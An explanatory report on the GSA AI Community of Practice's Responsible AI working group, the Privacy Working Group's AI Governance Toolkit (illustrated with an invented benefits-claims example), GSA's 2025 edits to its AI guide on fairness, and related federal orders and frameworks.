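# The Responsible AI Working Group of the GSA AI Community of Practice and Its Guidance

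## What was the Responsible AI working group, and what became of it?

The Responsible AI working group brought together United States government employees during fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023) to share methods and written resources for using artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. It was one of three working groups in the AI Community of Practice, a network for government staff that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. GSA buys goods and technology for the rest of the federal government and manages much of its property.

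A community of practice is a group of people who share an interest in a subject, discuss and work on it together, and exchange techniques and materials (Freeman, Mohamed and Ewing, 2024, *5 essential elements for a successful artificial intelligence community of practice*, on a GSA website). Joining is voluntary. Unlike a regulator, the community cannot order an agency to do anything, and an agency that ignores its advice breaks no rule. Binding instructions on AI come from Congress, the president and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management.

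"Responsible AI", or "trustworthy AI" in some federal texts, means AI that an agency builds and uses with proper care for the people it affects. Fairness means that a system does not treat some groups of people worse than others without good reason. Transparency means that people can find out that an agency is using AI and how the system reaches its results. Accountability means that an identifiable person or office answers for what the system does. Risk management means routinely working out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and then reducing the danger, both before and after a system goes into use. These are the ordinary meanings of the terms. GSA's public pages about the community do not define the last four individually, so how the working group understood them is unknown.

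### A launch in 2019, not 2020

In October 2016, GSA was about to announce an earlier community on how AI could improve services to citizens, according to Nextgov's *GSA Organizing New Artificial Intelligence Group* (2016). The present community goes back to a White House summit on AI on September 9, 2019. Anil Cheriyan described a plan there to connect people in government already using AI. He directed GSA's Technology Transformation Services, which helps agencies modernize their technology. GovLoop's *GSA to launch AI community of practice center of excellence* lists the next steps as hiring someone to lead the work and then launching the community.

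That person was Steven Babitch. In *GSA Launches Artificial Intelligence Community of Practice*, published on November 5, 2019, he announced that the community had held its kickoff at GSA the week before, with sessions on chatbots, AI in grant making and a framework for judging whether a problem suits an AI solution (Babitch, 2019). Its executive sponsors were Cheriyan and Suzette Kent, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, whose office is part of OMB. Babitch tied the launch to Executive Order 13859, the February 2019 order on maintaining American leadership in AI.

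GSA's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2023* gives a different account, dating the founding to 2020 and attributing it to the AI in Government Act of 2020. The Act cannot have prompted the founding, because the same report's reference list dates it to January 1, 2021, some fourteen months after the kickoff. At most, the Act gave a firmer footing to a network that already existed. The year 2020 may refer to the federal fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2019, and so includes the kickoff. GSA does describe the community's role "in FY20" as foundational. But GSA has never explained the date, and its website still gives 2020, while Freeman and colleagues give 2019. The November 2019 post is the best evidence because Babitch wrote it within days of the event.

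The working groups came later. At a GSA event on January 29, 2020, Babitch talked about choosing the most important areas of practice, "like ethics or privacy", and forming groups to find specific problems to solve in each, according to Federal Times' *What's in store for the GSA's AI community of practice* (2020). In the middle of that year, his team was still trying to build smaller, "more action-oriented" groups and was "framing that right now", he said in Ross's *Executive Interview* (2020), which survives as a repost on a blog.

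GSA also took a while to adopt the word "responsible". In 2019 it wrote of the "thoughtful adoption" of AI, and an archived copy of its page *Artificial Intelligence Community* from December 18, 2020 still used that phrase. A later version of the page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Community*, added the mission of supporting "the practical implementation of responsible AI". By then the community had also run a series of events on AI and privacy and one on "Inclusive AI". Freeman and colleagues write that the community adapted its program to Executive Order 13960, the December 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and to the AI Training Act of 2022. Their examples of this change are redesigned competitions and a new format for messages to members, and do not include working groups.

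### The group in fiscal year 2023

Nearly all public information about the Responsible AI working group comes from a few lines in the 2023 annual report. Leo Meister of the Department of Health and Human Services and Marian Adly of the Department of Veterans Affairs led the group. Neither worked for GSA. The other two groups dealt with natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers) and computer vision (the analysis of images by computers). Their leads came from GSA, the departments of Energy, Transportation and Defense, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

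According to GSA, all three groups met regularly to discuss practices, tools and resources in their fields and to produce resources for others. GSA credits them jointly with two publications, an AI Governance Toolkit and a set of "Data Model Cards", but doesn't say which group did what. The toolkit has an earlier date, January 2022, and carries the name of a different body, the community's Privacy Working Group.

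GSA gave no start date for the Responsible AI group, and public sources only narrow it to a range. Babitch's interview suggests that the community's first working groups formed no earlier than mid-2020, and this one was running in fiscal 2023.

Searches under the group's name and the names of its leads also turn up no minutes, agendas or list of members. The annual report links to a "Responsible AI Focus Area" on MAX.gov, a collaboration site for federal staff, where GSA also kept materials from the community's events and monthly open forums. The lack of public records is therefore weak evidence about how active the group was, because a government network that works on internal sites will leave few public records however often it meets.

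In 2022, GSA formed a steering committee above the working groups to advise on the community's direction and programming. In fiscal 2023 it had eight members, six from federal agencies and two from universities. They rewrote the community's vision, which became the responsible deployment of AI as "an integral and normalized practice" in government. Responsible AI was therefore the stated aim of the whole community as well as the subject of one working group.

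### Growth through training

The community grew fast in fiscal 2023, the year for which the working group is on record. It had 959 members in December 2020 and only 1,219 at the start of fiscal 2023. By the end of that fiscal year, it had 2,895 members from 90 federal and local agencies and had held 27 government-wide events.

Of the year's 1,676 new members, 1,035 joined in September 2023. GSA attributes the surge to a training series that Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI designed for the community. The institute taught six sessions between September 18 and 28, and 4,842 federal employees attended at least one. About a third of them held leadership roles in their agencies. The best-attended session was about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that underlie chatbots.

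The series had a legal basis in the AI Training Act, and GSA repeated it on a larger scale with OMB in the autumn of 2024. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) gives the figures: 21 sessions, and more than 14,000 people registered from nearly 200 government organizations. George Washington University's law school taught a track on buying AI, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy one on leadership and policy, and Stanford a technical one. (The 14,000 are registrations and the 4,842 are people who turned up, so the two numbers do not compare directly.)

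GSA's *Community of Practice*, a page written after fiscal year 2024, lists more than 12,000 members from over 100 federal, state and local agencies. Anyone eligible who has signed up to the mailing list counts as a member, so the total is a fair measure of how many government employees wanted news and training about AI. It does not show how large the Responsible AI working group was, and GSA published no figure for that.

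### Off the list

The same later page lists a new set of groups, none of which is for responsible AI. GSA had by then divided them into two kinds. Four "working groups" served the community itself: event planning, community outreach, external collaborations, and tools and resources. Five "practice areas" covered technical subjects: generative AI, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), AI security, natural language processing, and computer vision.

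Two of the three 2023 working groups reappear as practice areas, but the Responsible AI group does not. GSA did not explain why, or announce that the group had closed, merged with another or finished its work. It said only that practice areas would "continue to evolve" with members' interests. The members may have continued their work in another group, such as the one for tools and resources, but no public document shows this.

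The timing suggests that the change of administration in January 2025 did not cause the omission. In September 2024, Freeman and colleagues named the same five subjects as examples of what members led discussions on, and did not include responsible AI. Because their list gives only examples, it does not prove that the group had gone by then, but it does suggest that the new line-up was in place under the Biden administration.

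### The community in late 2026

The community itself continues. It began in Technology Transformation Services and now belongs to GSA's Office of Governmentwide Policy, according to the November 4, 2026 version of GSA's *About the community*. An executive steering committee meets at least monthly, sets the agenda and coordinates the work. Its seven members are all federal officials, from the departments of Energy, Agriculture and State, the National Labor Relations Board, the National Science Foundation, OMB and GSA. When GSA listed their job titles in June 2026, most were data, technology or AI chiefs or their deputies. Only one of them, Gio Altamirano Rayo of the State Department, also sat on the 2023 committee, whose university members have left.

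Membership is now also open to people in academia with a .edu address. The community meets online on the second Thursday of each month, and in the autumn of 2026 it ran a hackathon on AI agents, according to GSA's *SI Community of Practice*. GSA still refers to "active working groups" but no longer names them on these pages, so it is unclear whether any of them deals with responsible AI today.

GSA also lists five legal authorities under which the community operates: the AI Training Act; two 2025 OMB memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it; and two executive orders by President Donald Trump, one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI and one on AI education for young people. The list omits Executive Order 13960, which GSA named in the 2023 report as one of the mandates to which the community adapted its program. It also omits the AI in Government Act, which supposedly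 prompted the community's founding.

GSA still uses the word "responsible" to describe the community. The community's purpose is to promote the "responsible, trustworthy, and effective adoption" of AI, and GSA credits it with guiding responsible practice in the federal government. On a staging copy of the community's page from about December 2025, GSA also wrote of AI tools that agencies use in ways that are "transparent, equitable, and secure". The front page of October 2026 opens with almost the same description of the community, but without that sentence. A staging copy is a working version of a website, so the sentence may never have reached the public page.

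Most visibly, the network's name has changed. GSA now calls it the SI Community of Practice, for "super intelligence", because of a White House executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order requires executive departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts.

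The order defines "superintelligence" (SI) as whatever the United States Code already covers under "artificial intelligence", namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Technology companies usually use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond that of any human, but the order sets no such threshold. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser also received 60 days to draft a legal definition. For now the two terms cover the same systems, so this report uses "AI" for both.

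Agencies have applied the order unevenly. In December 2026, Giella found "AI" and "SI" together on pages of the State and Energy departments. GSA was more thorough with the community's page. Between June and November, it changed "AI" to "SI" in the mission, the vision and the name. It left "AI" in the titles of the memoranda and orders, and in the community's goal of offering members "learning sessions on AI ethics".

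## What does the community's toolkit ask an agency to do?

The AI Governance Toolkit is a 16-page document for agency staff who are planning an AI system that may handle personal information. It includes a map of the officials who should take part and questions for the phases of the work. For most questions, it also lists the people who should answer and the records that should result.

### Who wrote the toolkit and the model cards

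The Responsible AI working group probably did not write the Federal AI Community of Practice's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Toolkit* (2022). The toolkit bears the Privacy Working Group's name and lists six contributors: Andy Riordan and Richard Speidel of GSA; Kameron Cox, Luz Irazabal and John Nelson of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS); and Holly Beckstrom of the Department of Agriculture. Neither of the Responsible AI group's leads in fiscal year 2023 is among them.

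In its annual report for that year, the Federal AI Community of Practice credited three working groups with the toolkit. They may have reissued or promoted an existing document, but GSA has not explained the discrepancy. The date and names in the toolkit are better evidence than one line in a later report, so the credit belongs to the privacy group.

The "Data Model Cards" have a stronger tie to the Responsible AI group, because the annual report's link for them leads to that group's area on MAX.gov. OMB runs that site, and its *MAX Frequently Asked Questions* says that only people with government email addresses can have access. OMB has since moved the site's community content to connect.gov. No public copy of the cards has turned up, so this report can't describe what they contained.

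Even the toolkit's title is ambiguous, because its cards could have been model cards, data cards or both. A model card is a short document that records what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Federal staff can make one with *Model Card Generator*, a public tool from the Census Bureau's xD technology team that prompts them to describe a model's uses, data and performance. A data card describes a dataset. CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* contains separate Defense Department templates for the two kinds of card.

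### Nine principles and twelve roles

The privacy group built its toolkit on the Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs), which go back to a 1973 report by a federal advisory committee. The Federal Privacy Council's *Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* lists nine:

- Authority: the agency has a legal basis for collecting and using personal information.
- Minimization: it collects only what it needs and keeps it only as long as necessary.
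- Purpose specification and use limitation: it states its purpose and keeps to compatible uses.
- Quality and integrity: the information is accurate, relevant and current enough to be fair to the person.
- Security: safeguards match the harm that misuse or loss would cause.
- Individual participation: people have a say, through consent where practicable, and can complain.
- Access and amendment: people can see and correct their information.
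- Transparency: the agency gives clear notice of what it does with the information.
- Accountability: it monitors and documents its own compliance.

The council says that the FIPPs "are not requirements" in themselves. The Privacy Act of 1974, however, puts principles of this kind into law.

The toolkit's stakeholder map is a diagram that arranges twelve roles among the principles. The roles include the chief officers for information, information security, privacy and data; the records officer; the lawyers; the civil rights office; data scientists; and the system's users. The privacy group drew the map because staff may not know where to start a conversation about privacy. The map helps staff work out whom to invite, which principle each person can support and what documents they need to produce together.

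The positions on the map are only a starting point, since the group encourages agencies to move roles around and add new ones. The question tables match roles to topics more firmly. For example, they assign data quality to data scientists and the chief data officer, and telling people that an algorithm is being used to the privacy officer, designers and communications staff.

The map has only eight labels. It separates purpose specification from use limitation, and it has no label for authority or for access and amendment. A team that used only the map could therefore forget to check its legal authority, although the questions do cover it. The map probably follows an older DHS list, since DHS adopted a set of eight principles in 2008, according to its *Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs)* (2015), and half of the toolkit's contributors worked there.

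### The questions, with an invented example

Suppose a benefits agency receives more claims than its staff can check. It wants a model to rank claims by how likely they are to contain an error, so that reviewers can start with the most likely ones. The agency, model and figures in this example are fictional, but federal agencies already use AI to analyze veterans' benefit claims, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

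The team begins by identifying the problem. The privacy group asks what purpose the algorithm serves, what result the agency expects, whether the agency has authority to collect and keep the data, and where the data came from. Program managers and users help answer the question about purpose, and lawyers and privacy officials help answer the one about authority. In the example, the agency writes down that the model will find errors sooner and will not approve or deny any claim. Its lawyers conclude that checking claims is compatible with the purpose for which people supplied their earnings records.

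Two of the records for this phase recur throughout the toolkit. A privacy impact assessment describes how a system handles personal information and how the agency will reduce the risks. A system of records notice tells the public about a "system of records", which a notice in the Federal Register (2008) defines as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or identifying number. Federal law already requires both documents where they apply, whether or not a system uses AI. DHS was using privacy impact assessments to build the FIPPs into its work years before the toolkit, as its *Privacy Policy* (2008) explains. Much of what the toolkit adds is therefore a set of AI questions for officials to answer in familiar paperwork.

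Next the team gathers data. It has to say how it protects the data, how people receive notice and give consent, how long it will keep the records, and whether the data represent the people concerned. The chief data officer and data scientists answer the last question in an inventory of the agency's data. The group also asks, "Who decides acceptable data quality/bias?", and leaves the answer to each agency. In the example, 20 percent of new claims arrive on paper, but only 8 percent of the past claims available for training are paper claims, because the agency never scanned its older files. The model will be trained on few paper claims and may handle them badly.

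The phase for creating and testing algorithms has the most technical questions. They cover how accurate an output must be given the rates of false positives and false negatives, how the team will detect biased outputs, whether someone else can reproduce the tests, and whether the model would work about as well with less personal information. The program's managers and data scientists set the accuracy threshold. Data scientists, the chief data officer and a civil rights representative look for bias. The results go on the model card.

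In the example, the team tests the model on 1,000 past claims, of which 100 contain errors. A false positive is a sound claim that the model sends for review, which delays payment. A false negative is a faulty claim that goes through unchecked. The numbers depend on how high a score a claim needs before staff review it:

| Cut-off | Claims reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed (false negatives) | Sound claims delayed (false positives) |
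|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 115 | 70 | 30 | 45 |
| Low | 270 | 90 | 10 | 180 |

The low cut-off catches 20 more errors than the high one but delays 135 more people whose claims were sound. Overall accuracy doesn't help the agency choose, because a model that flagged nothing would be right for 90 percent of claims and catch no errors, while the low cut-off is right for only 81 percent. The agency has to decide how many delays it will accept to catch one more error, and it picks the high cut-off because it has too few reviewers for the low one.

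The team then splits the results by how people applied. Of the 1,000 claims, 800 came in online and 200 on paper, and a tenth of the claims in each group contained errors. The model misses 30 percent of the errors in both groups (24 of 80 online and 6 of 20 on paper). But it delays 15 percent of the sound paper claims (27 of 180), six times the rate for sound online claims (18 of 720, or 2.5 percent).

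So the model treats the groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. A higher cut-off for paper claims might reduce the delays to 9 of 180, or 5 percent, but the model might then miss 10 of the 20 faulty paper claims instead of 6. The civil rights office objects to the gap in delays, and the program's managers want to go ahead. Using the toolkit has involved the right people in the decision, but it doesn't include a rule for settling their dispute.

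In the toolkit's sequence, updating comes before deployment and means testing promising models on new data. It is the only phase without its own page of questions, and has just a short description and a tip to know who is documenting changes to the data or the algorithm. The testing phase includes a question that also applies here, about what happens when a form changes after a team has built an algorithm to read it. In the example, the agency redesigns its paper form, and the model misses 12 of 20 faulty paper claims in a new batch. The toolkit suggests going back to gathering data after significant changes, so the team collects claims on the new form, retrains the model and records the new version.

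At deployment, the questions concern the people affected. They cover how a person knows that they are "being subjected to an algorithmic process", whether they can see and correct their data, and whether the system's purpose has changed over time. The system's owner and the privacy officer answer most of these questions and update the impact assessment, the public notice and the model card. The example agency starts with one regional office, mentions the model in its letters to claimants and lets them correct an earnings figure.

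The privacy group also advises agencies to give users a way to send feedback, and to check for "reinforcement bias". It does not define the term, which usually means that a system's own results distort what it learns later. If the example agency retrains its model on past reviews, the 30 errors that nobody caught will look like sound claims, and the new model may learn to miss similar errors. Reviewers can limit this by also checking a random sample of claims that the model ranked low.

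### Questions without thresholds

The toolkit sets no minimum accuracy, chooses no measure of fairness and has no rule for when to stop a project. The privacy group wrote that it did not intend the toolkit as "a formula, guidance or a checklist", but as a set of considerations. (The tables look a lot like a checklist all the same, with a ticked box beside most of the officials and records.)

There is a good case for this restraint, because agencies use AI for very different things. A false positive might delay a benefit payment in one agency and lead to a wrongful arrest in another, so no single error rate would suit both. The law doesn't supply a common measure of fairness either. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), courts and regulators do not uniformly apply tests for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected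 group. A voluntary network also had no power to enforce a limit.

The drawback is that an agency can answer every question honestly and still launch a system that treats people badly. The hypothetical agency could record the gap between 2.5 and 15 percent on its model card, file all its privacy documents and proceed. The privacy group could have reduced this risk without imposing one limit on every agency, by asking each to write down before testing what gap between groups it would accept and who could halt the project. The toolkit has a similar question about an accuracy threshold, but none about fairness.

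The toolkit's focus on privacy leaves other gaps. Its questions are written for projects that may involve personal or other sensitive information, so they suit a claims system better than a model that uses only public data to decide which neighborhoods get inspections. According to the overview, the toolkit offers an approach to equity and accessibility as well as privacy, but it has several questions about bias and none about accessibility. The tables also include no question about how much authority staff should have to overrule the system.

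### What the toolkit took from GAO

The privacy group named GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) as its main model. GAO published this accountability framework about half a year before the toolkit. GAO's staff drew on a two-day forum of experts, interviews and published research, and counted a practice as key only if at least two independent sources described it as important. The framework has 31 practices, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring.

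Like GAO's framework, the toolkit divides governance into an organizational level and a system level, and it uses questions. It lists almost the same experts to involve, adding infrastructure and user experience. But GAO covers security and privacy together in one of its 31 practices, with two questions. The privacy group expanded that practice into a whole process and named the officials and records for an ordinary federal agency, which makes its toolkit easier for a project team to use.

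GAO went further in checking the answers by pairing its questions with procedures for auditors, who collect and examine documents and interview the people involved. On bias, they look at whether a system performs differently for different populations and whether attempts to fix the problem worked. An auditor who followed these steps at the invented agency would have good reason to question the delays to paper claims.

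GAO also covers what happens after launch much more fully. It expects agencies to set limits on how far a system's data and predictions may drift from their original pattern, based on the system's purpose and risks. If the drift exceeds those limits, the agency should retrain parts of the system and record each correction. Letting agencies set their own limits is a workable compromise between one limit for everyone and no limit, and the privacy group could have adopted it too.

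GAO still uses the framework. In September 2025, its director for information technology and cybersecurity told a House subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs "and other agencies can use this framework" when they choose and introduce AI systems (Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*). This advice was separate from GAO's formal recommendations to the department. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) also lists the framework among the key documents for governing the office's own use of AI.

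## What did GSA's guide say about fairness and accountability, and how was it changed?

Chapter 3 of GSA's *AI Guide for Government* contains the agency's fullest public advice on fair and accountable AI. The guide is a website for senior officials who decide what to spend on AI, and it requires no technical training. In 2023 the chapter treated diversity and equity as essential to responsible AI. By March 2025 GSA had removed the section that argued for this but left the practical questions about bias unchanged.

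### Who wrote the chapter

GSA's *Artificial intelligence guidance and resources* credits the guide to the AI Center of Excellence, a GSA team that helps agencies find uses for AI and build or buy the systems. GSA lists the center separately from the community of practice. No public document credits Chapter 3 to the Responsible AI working group, and GSA did not list the guide among the working groups' publications in the community's 2023 annual report.

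Chapter 3 has no named authors, and its first publication date is uncertain. GSA's list of announcements from 2020 to 2023 on the center's page does not include a launch. The earliest full text found is in a printout dated August 15, 2023. That text links to a NIST draft from March 2022, so it cannot be older than the draft.

Some of the wording comes from an earlier GSA document, the short, undated *CoE Guide to AI Ethics*. All of GSA's technology Centers of Excellence were following that guide by January 5, 2022, according to ATARC's *From Ethics to Operations* (2022), a policy survey by volunteers from a technology research center. One of the guide's 22 questions is whether the team has a process for finding ways an algorithm could discriminate against protected classes, either directly or through a proxy (such as a postcode that closely tracks race). A team had to answer "yes" to every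 question in a phase, and be able to defend its answers, before the project could move to the next phase.

In Chapter 3, the center kept the idea of questions that "foster discussions" but dropped the rule that a "no" stops the project. Dropping the rule probably weakened the advice more than any change GSA made to the chapter in 2025. The obvious reason is that the center could hold up its own projects but not another agency's. The old rule was also easier to satisfy than it looks, because many of the questions are only about whether a process exists, so a team with a poor process could truthfully answer yes.

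### Questions to ask early and often

The center advises teams to start asking questions while they are still trying out data, and warns that it is too late to begin once a complex system is nearly ready for use. Teams should ask different people the same question and write down the answers, which may change as the team learns. A team without an answer should plan to get one.

The questions come under four headings. "Focus on the root problem" is about whether the agency needs AI at all. The team asks whether it has considered alternatives, how it will measure success, and whether the system will benefit all users equally or help some at the expense of others. The center writes that if a team building a chatbot has no measure of accessibility, it has not asked the right questions.

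Under "Be accountable to the users", the users include people who receive benefits as well as government staff. The agency must be able to justify the system's results to them, and a person or team must take responsibility for the decisions behind the system. The main question is who is responsible for noticing and correcting unintended behavior. The center adds that, "at a minimum", a team should be able to link an abnormal result to its source in the training data. It concedes that this is often harder than people expect, especially in deep learning, where a model's behavior usually reflects a very large number of examples at once.

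The third heading, "Define and avoid harm", covers injury, loss of services or money, violations of rights, environmental damage and the erosion of democratic structures. Bias can affect who suffers these harms. For example, a self-driving car may be more likely to hit people who use mobility aids if most of the pedestrians in its training data are able-bodied. The center accepts that a team may be unable to remove all bias and that doing so "may not even be the goal", but it expects the team to look for bias in the data, the model, the design choices and the results. The questions include how to measure harm, who is directly and indirectly affected, and what data the team needs "to ensure equitable outcomes".

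The center doesn't define equitable outcomes. Its questions would probably reveal the unequal delays at the hypothetical benefits agency, but, like the toolkit's questions, they would not settle the dispute about those delays.

"Monitor the outcomes" deals with the period after launch. Teams ask whether managers regularly review changes, whether automatic checks would catch a decline in the model's performance, and whether an auditor could find the cause of a wrong or inequitable result. They also ask whether people receive clear notice of the system and of the factors that matter to a decision, and whether they can contest, correct or appeal the result, "or even opt out". The toolkit also covers notice and correction, but the option to opt out goes beyond it.

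The center describes the questions as "not official standards or policy", and adds on the chapter's closing page, GSA's *Moving forward*, that answering them does not ensure compliance with any standard. Unlike the toolkit, the chapter does not list which officials should answer the questions or where they should record the result.

### Two technical choices that affect fairness

In the 2023 text, the center used two examples to show that decisions which look purely technical can affect how a system treats people.

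The first is how to handle missing values in training data. The center mostly discusses groups with too few records in the dataset, although "missing values" usually means blanks in individual records. A team can collect more records from these groups or discard some from the others, which may lower the overall quality of the data.

The invented benefits agency had this problem with paper claims. Suppose 800 of its 10,000 past claims are on paper, but paper claims make up 20 percent of new ones. To match that share, the agency could discard 6,000 online claims and train the model on the remaining 4,000, or it could scan another 1,500 paper files and keep all the existing claims. The second option looks better, but the center points out that collecting more data raises new questions: how the team will get the data, whether it will pay participants ethically, and how it will protect what may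 be even more sensitive information.

The second example is about choosing what to measure. A health insurance company wanted to find the patients most in need and coordinate their care better. It measured need by past spending on health care. The center explains that White people were more likely to use the health care system, so the company underestimated the needs of the sickest Black patients.

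The center doesn't name its source, but the case closely resembles a well-known study that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019. For example, of two equally ill patients, one might receive $9,000 of care in a year and the other, who sees doctors less often, $5,000. A model that predicts both amounts exactly would still rank the first patient well ahead of the second for extra help. If Black patients more often receive less care than equally ill patients of other races, the model will pass over them even though it never uses race. Better predictions of spending would not fix this, so the team has to predict something closer to illness, or at least check whether patients with the same score are equally sick across groups.

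### What GSA cut and what it kept

As late as June 2024, GSA (2024) headlined a blog post with its focus on "transparent" and "equitable" AI. The 2023 version of Chapter 3 belongs to that period. Its introduction described diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility (DEIA) as essential, though not sufficient, for responsible AI, and a separate section explained why. The full text of GSA's *AI Guide for Government* from January 2026 shows the differences:

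| Part of Chapter 3 | August 2023 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | DEIA essential; bias against marginalized groups among the worst dangers | Priorities are accuracy, explainability, security and privacy; no mention of bias |
| DEIA section, with the two examples | Present | Gone |
| Advice to review models on the assumption that they are biased | Present | Gone |
| "Mitigation of harmful bias" as part of responsibility | Present | Present |
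| Questions about bias and "equitable outcomes" | Present | Present |

GSA made the cut in early 2025. An archived copy of the section's own page, GSA's *Why is DEIA essential for a responsible and trustworthy AI in practice?*, dates from February 22 of that year. The section was missing from the guide's table of contents by March 4. (The February copy introduces the two examples but doesn't contain them, which may be a fault in the archiving or an early edit.)

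The revised text is still in place. The introduction to GSA's *Responsible and Trustworthy AI Implementation* had the same four priorities on November 30, 2026. A June 2026 copy of GSA's *Ask questions often and repeatedly* has the same questions about bias as the 2023 version.

The new introduction adds warnings about attacks on AI systems, corrupted data and models that become less reliable over time, whereas the 2023 introduction mentioned security only in lists. But the revision left some inconsistencies. The next section still introduces its list of what responsibility includes with "As discussed previously", although the list includes harmful bias, which the introduction no longer discusses. The introduction also promises "objective insights" from AI, while Chapter 1 still treats the idea that AI is always more objective than humans as a myth.

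### The orders of 2025

GSA has not publicly explained the change to the guide, and no press report about it has been found. The most likely cause is the new administration's campaign against diversity programs. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an order to end such programs in the federal government. GSA's *Termination of DEI Policies and Directives at U.S. General Services Administration* (2025), signed three days later, ordered the removal of "all references to DEI Programs" from the agency's internal and external websites.

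The timing fits, since GSA told staff to wait 30 days before removing anything directly from its main website, and that period ended on February 22, the date of the archived DEIA page. Still, this evidence is circumstantial. The guide is on the Centers of Excellence's own site, where the wait may not have applied, and the deleted section was about building AI, not a diversity program for staff. GSA was more explicit about some other documents. In a separate directive, it ordered that material on a procurement program be revised to "remove DEI and sustainability language that was inserted by the last ...".

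Several agencies took down diversity material after the president's order, according to CTV News' *U.S. agencies begin removing DEI guidance from websites in Trump crackdown*. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, GSA changed its procurement rules in February 2025 to apply two of the president's orders, 14151 and 14173, and then sent suspension notices to contractors that used diversity language in marketing materials or job descriptions. Within GSA, the technology team 18F edited or deleted pages in the administration's first days, as 404 Media reported in *GitHub Is Showing the Trump Administration Scrubbing Government Web Pages*. In one hiring document, the team changed "factors of equity" to "other factors".

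The DEIA section was cut months before Trump signed a July 2025 order against "woke AI" in the federal government, so the order cannot explain the cut. The order set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and OMB issued a memorandum in December on putting them into practice. The order and memorandum may have made GSA less likely to restore the section. Both deal mainly with ideological bias in a model's answers, whereas the models in the center's examples serve some groups of people worse than others.

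### The case for each version

18F removed advice that people describe their appearance at the start of meetings, and press accounts differed on what the advice was for. 404 Media reported the removal as a loss of help for blind and visually impaired colleagues. *Triggered No More*, from the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, presented the advice as a way to tell blind listeners whether the meeting was racially diverse enough. That argument was about how staff should talk to one another and has little bearing on whether an agency should test its AI for unequal results.

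A better argument for revising Chapter 3 is that the center had combined two claims that a reader might want to judge separately. One is that a team should check whether its system works worse for some groups, which it can do with data. The other is that diverse teams make better technical choices. The center offered no evidence for the second claim and wrote only that such teams "could be better positioned" to suggest good measures. The term "equitable outcomes" is also ambiguous. It could mean similar error rates for different groups or similar final results. An agency may be able to achieve similar final results only by treating people differently according to their group, which many people consider unfair. Advice about accuracy and reliability avoids this dispute.

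But the health example shows that accuracy is not enough. A model that predicts spending perfectly would meet the new introduction's standard of "consistent, verifiable results based on high-quality data" and still fail to identify very sick people. A team using the surviving questions could catch the mistake, since they cover both the choice of measures and unequal effects. However, a senior official who reads only the introduction will now find four priorities that don't include fairness. Officials who reach the questions no longer have an example of what can go wrong when a team chooses the wrong measure.

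GSA could have removed the diversity language and kept the examples. The insurance company made a measurement error, and anyone who wants extra care to go to the sickest patients has a reason to correct it. GSA also still addresses bias elsewhere. Its *Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), in a copy printed that October, lists studying "potential algorithmic bias in federal services and procurement processes" among the agency's own uses of AI.

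## How did this advice relate to the executive order, the NIST framework and OMB's rules?

GSA's toolkit and guide cover much of what OMB later required, but no public document shows that OMB took its rules from them. When they were published, agencies already had an executive order with nine principles for using AI, but OMB did not issue detailed rules until March 2024, more than three years after the order.

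The executive order and OMB's memoranda bind agencies, while NIST's framework is voluntary. None of them gives members of the public a right they can enforce in court.

### Nine principles and a list of uses

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on December 3, 2020, and it appeared in the Federal Register (2020) five days later. Agencies must follow its nine principles when they design, develop, buy or use AI:

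1. Lawful and respectful of the nation's values: the agency obeys the Constitution and the law, including on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
2. Purposeful and performance-driven: the benefits "significantly outweigh the risks", and the agency can assess and manage those risks.
3. Accurate, reliable and effective: the agency uses a system only for the kind of task it was trained for.
4. Safe, secure and resilient: the system can withstand attacks and other misuse.
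5. Understandable: experts, users and others can follow its workings and results well enough for their purposes.
6. Responsible and traceable: people have clear roles, and the agency documents the system as far as practicable.
7. Regularly monitored: the agency keeps testing the system and can switch it off.
8. Transparent: the agency gives Congress, the public and others relevant information about its use of AI.
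9. Accountable: the agency enforces safeguards, audits its compliance and trains the staff involved.

The order's first principle includes civil rights, but only as part of obeying existing law. The order does not use the words "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", so an agency could comply with that principle and still treat groups unequally in ways the law allows.

The order's most concrete requirement was that each agency inventory its non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year and publish the inventory as far as practicable. Agencies also had to check existing systems against the order and plan to fix or retire any that did not comply. The order does not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or independent regulators, or to AI inside common products such as word processors.

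Under the order, agencies were also "expected" to take part in interagency bodies, and a council of chief information officers was to recommend some that they "may elect" to join. The order does not name the AI Community of Practice. GSA's main task was to open an AI track in its Presidential Innovation Fellows program, which brings outside experts into agencies.

GSA no longer lists the order among the community's legal authorities, but OMB still cited it as current policy in April 2025. Congress has since written the inventory requirement into law, so it no longer depends on the order alone.

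### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023 for any organization that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and an organization's attitude to risk. "Map" means establishing what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding which risks to act on, how to act on them and whether to go ahead with the system.

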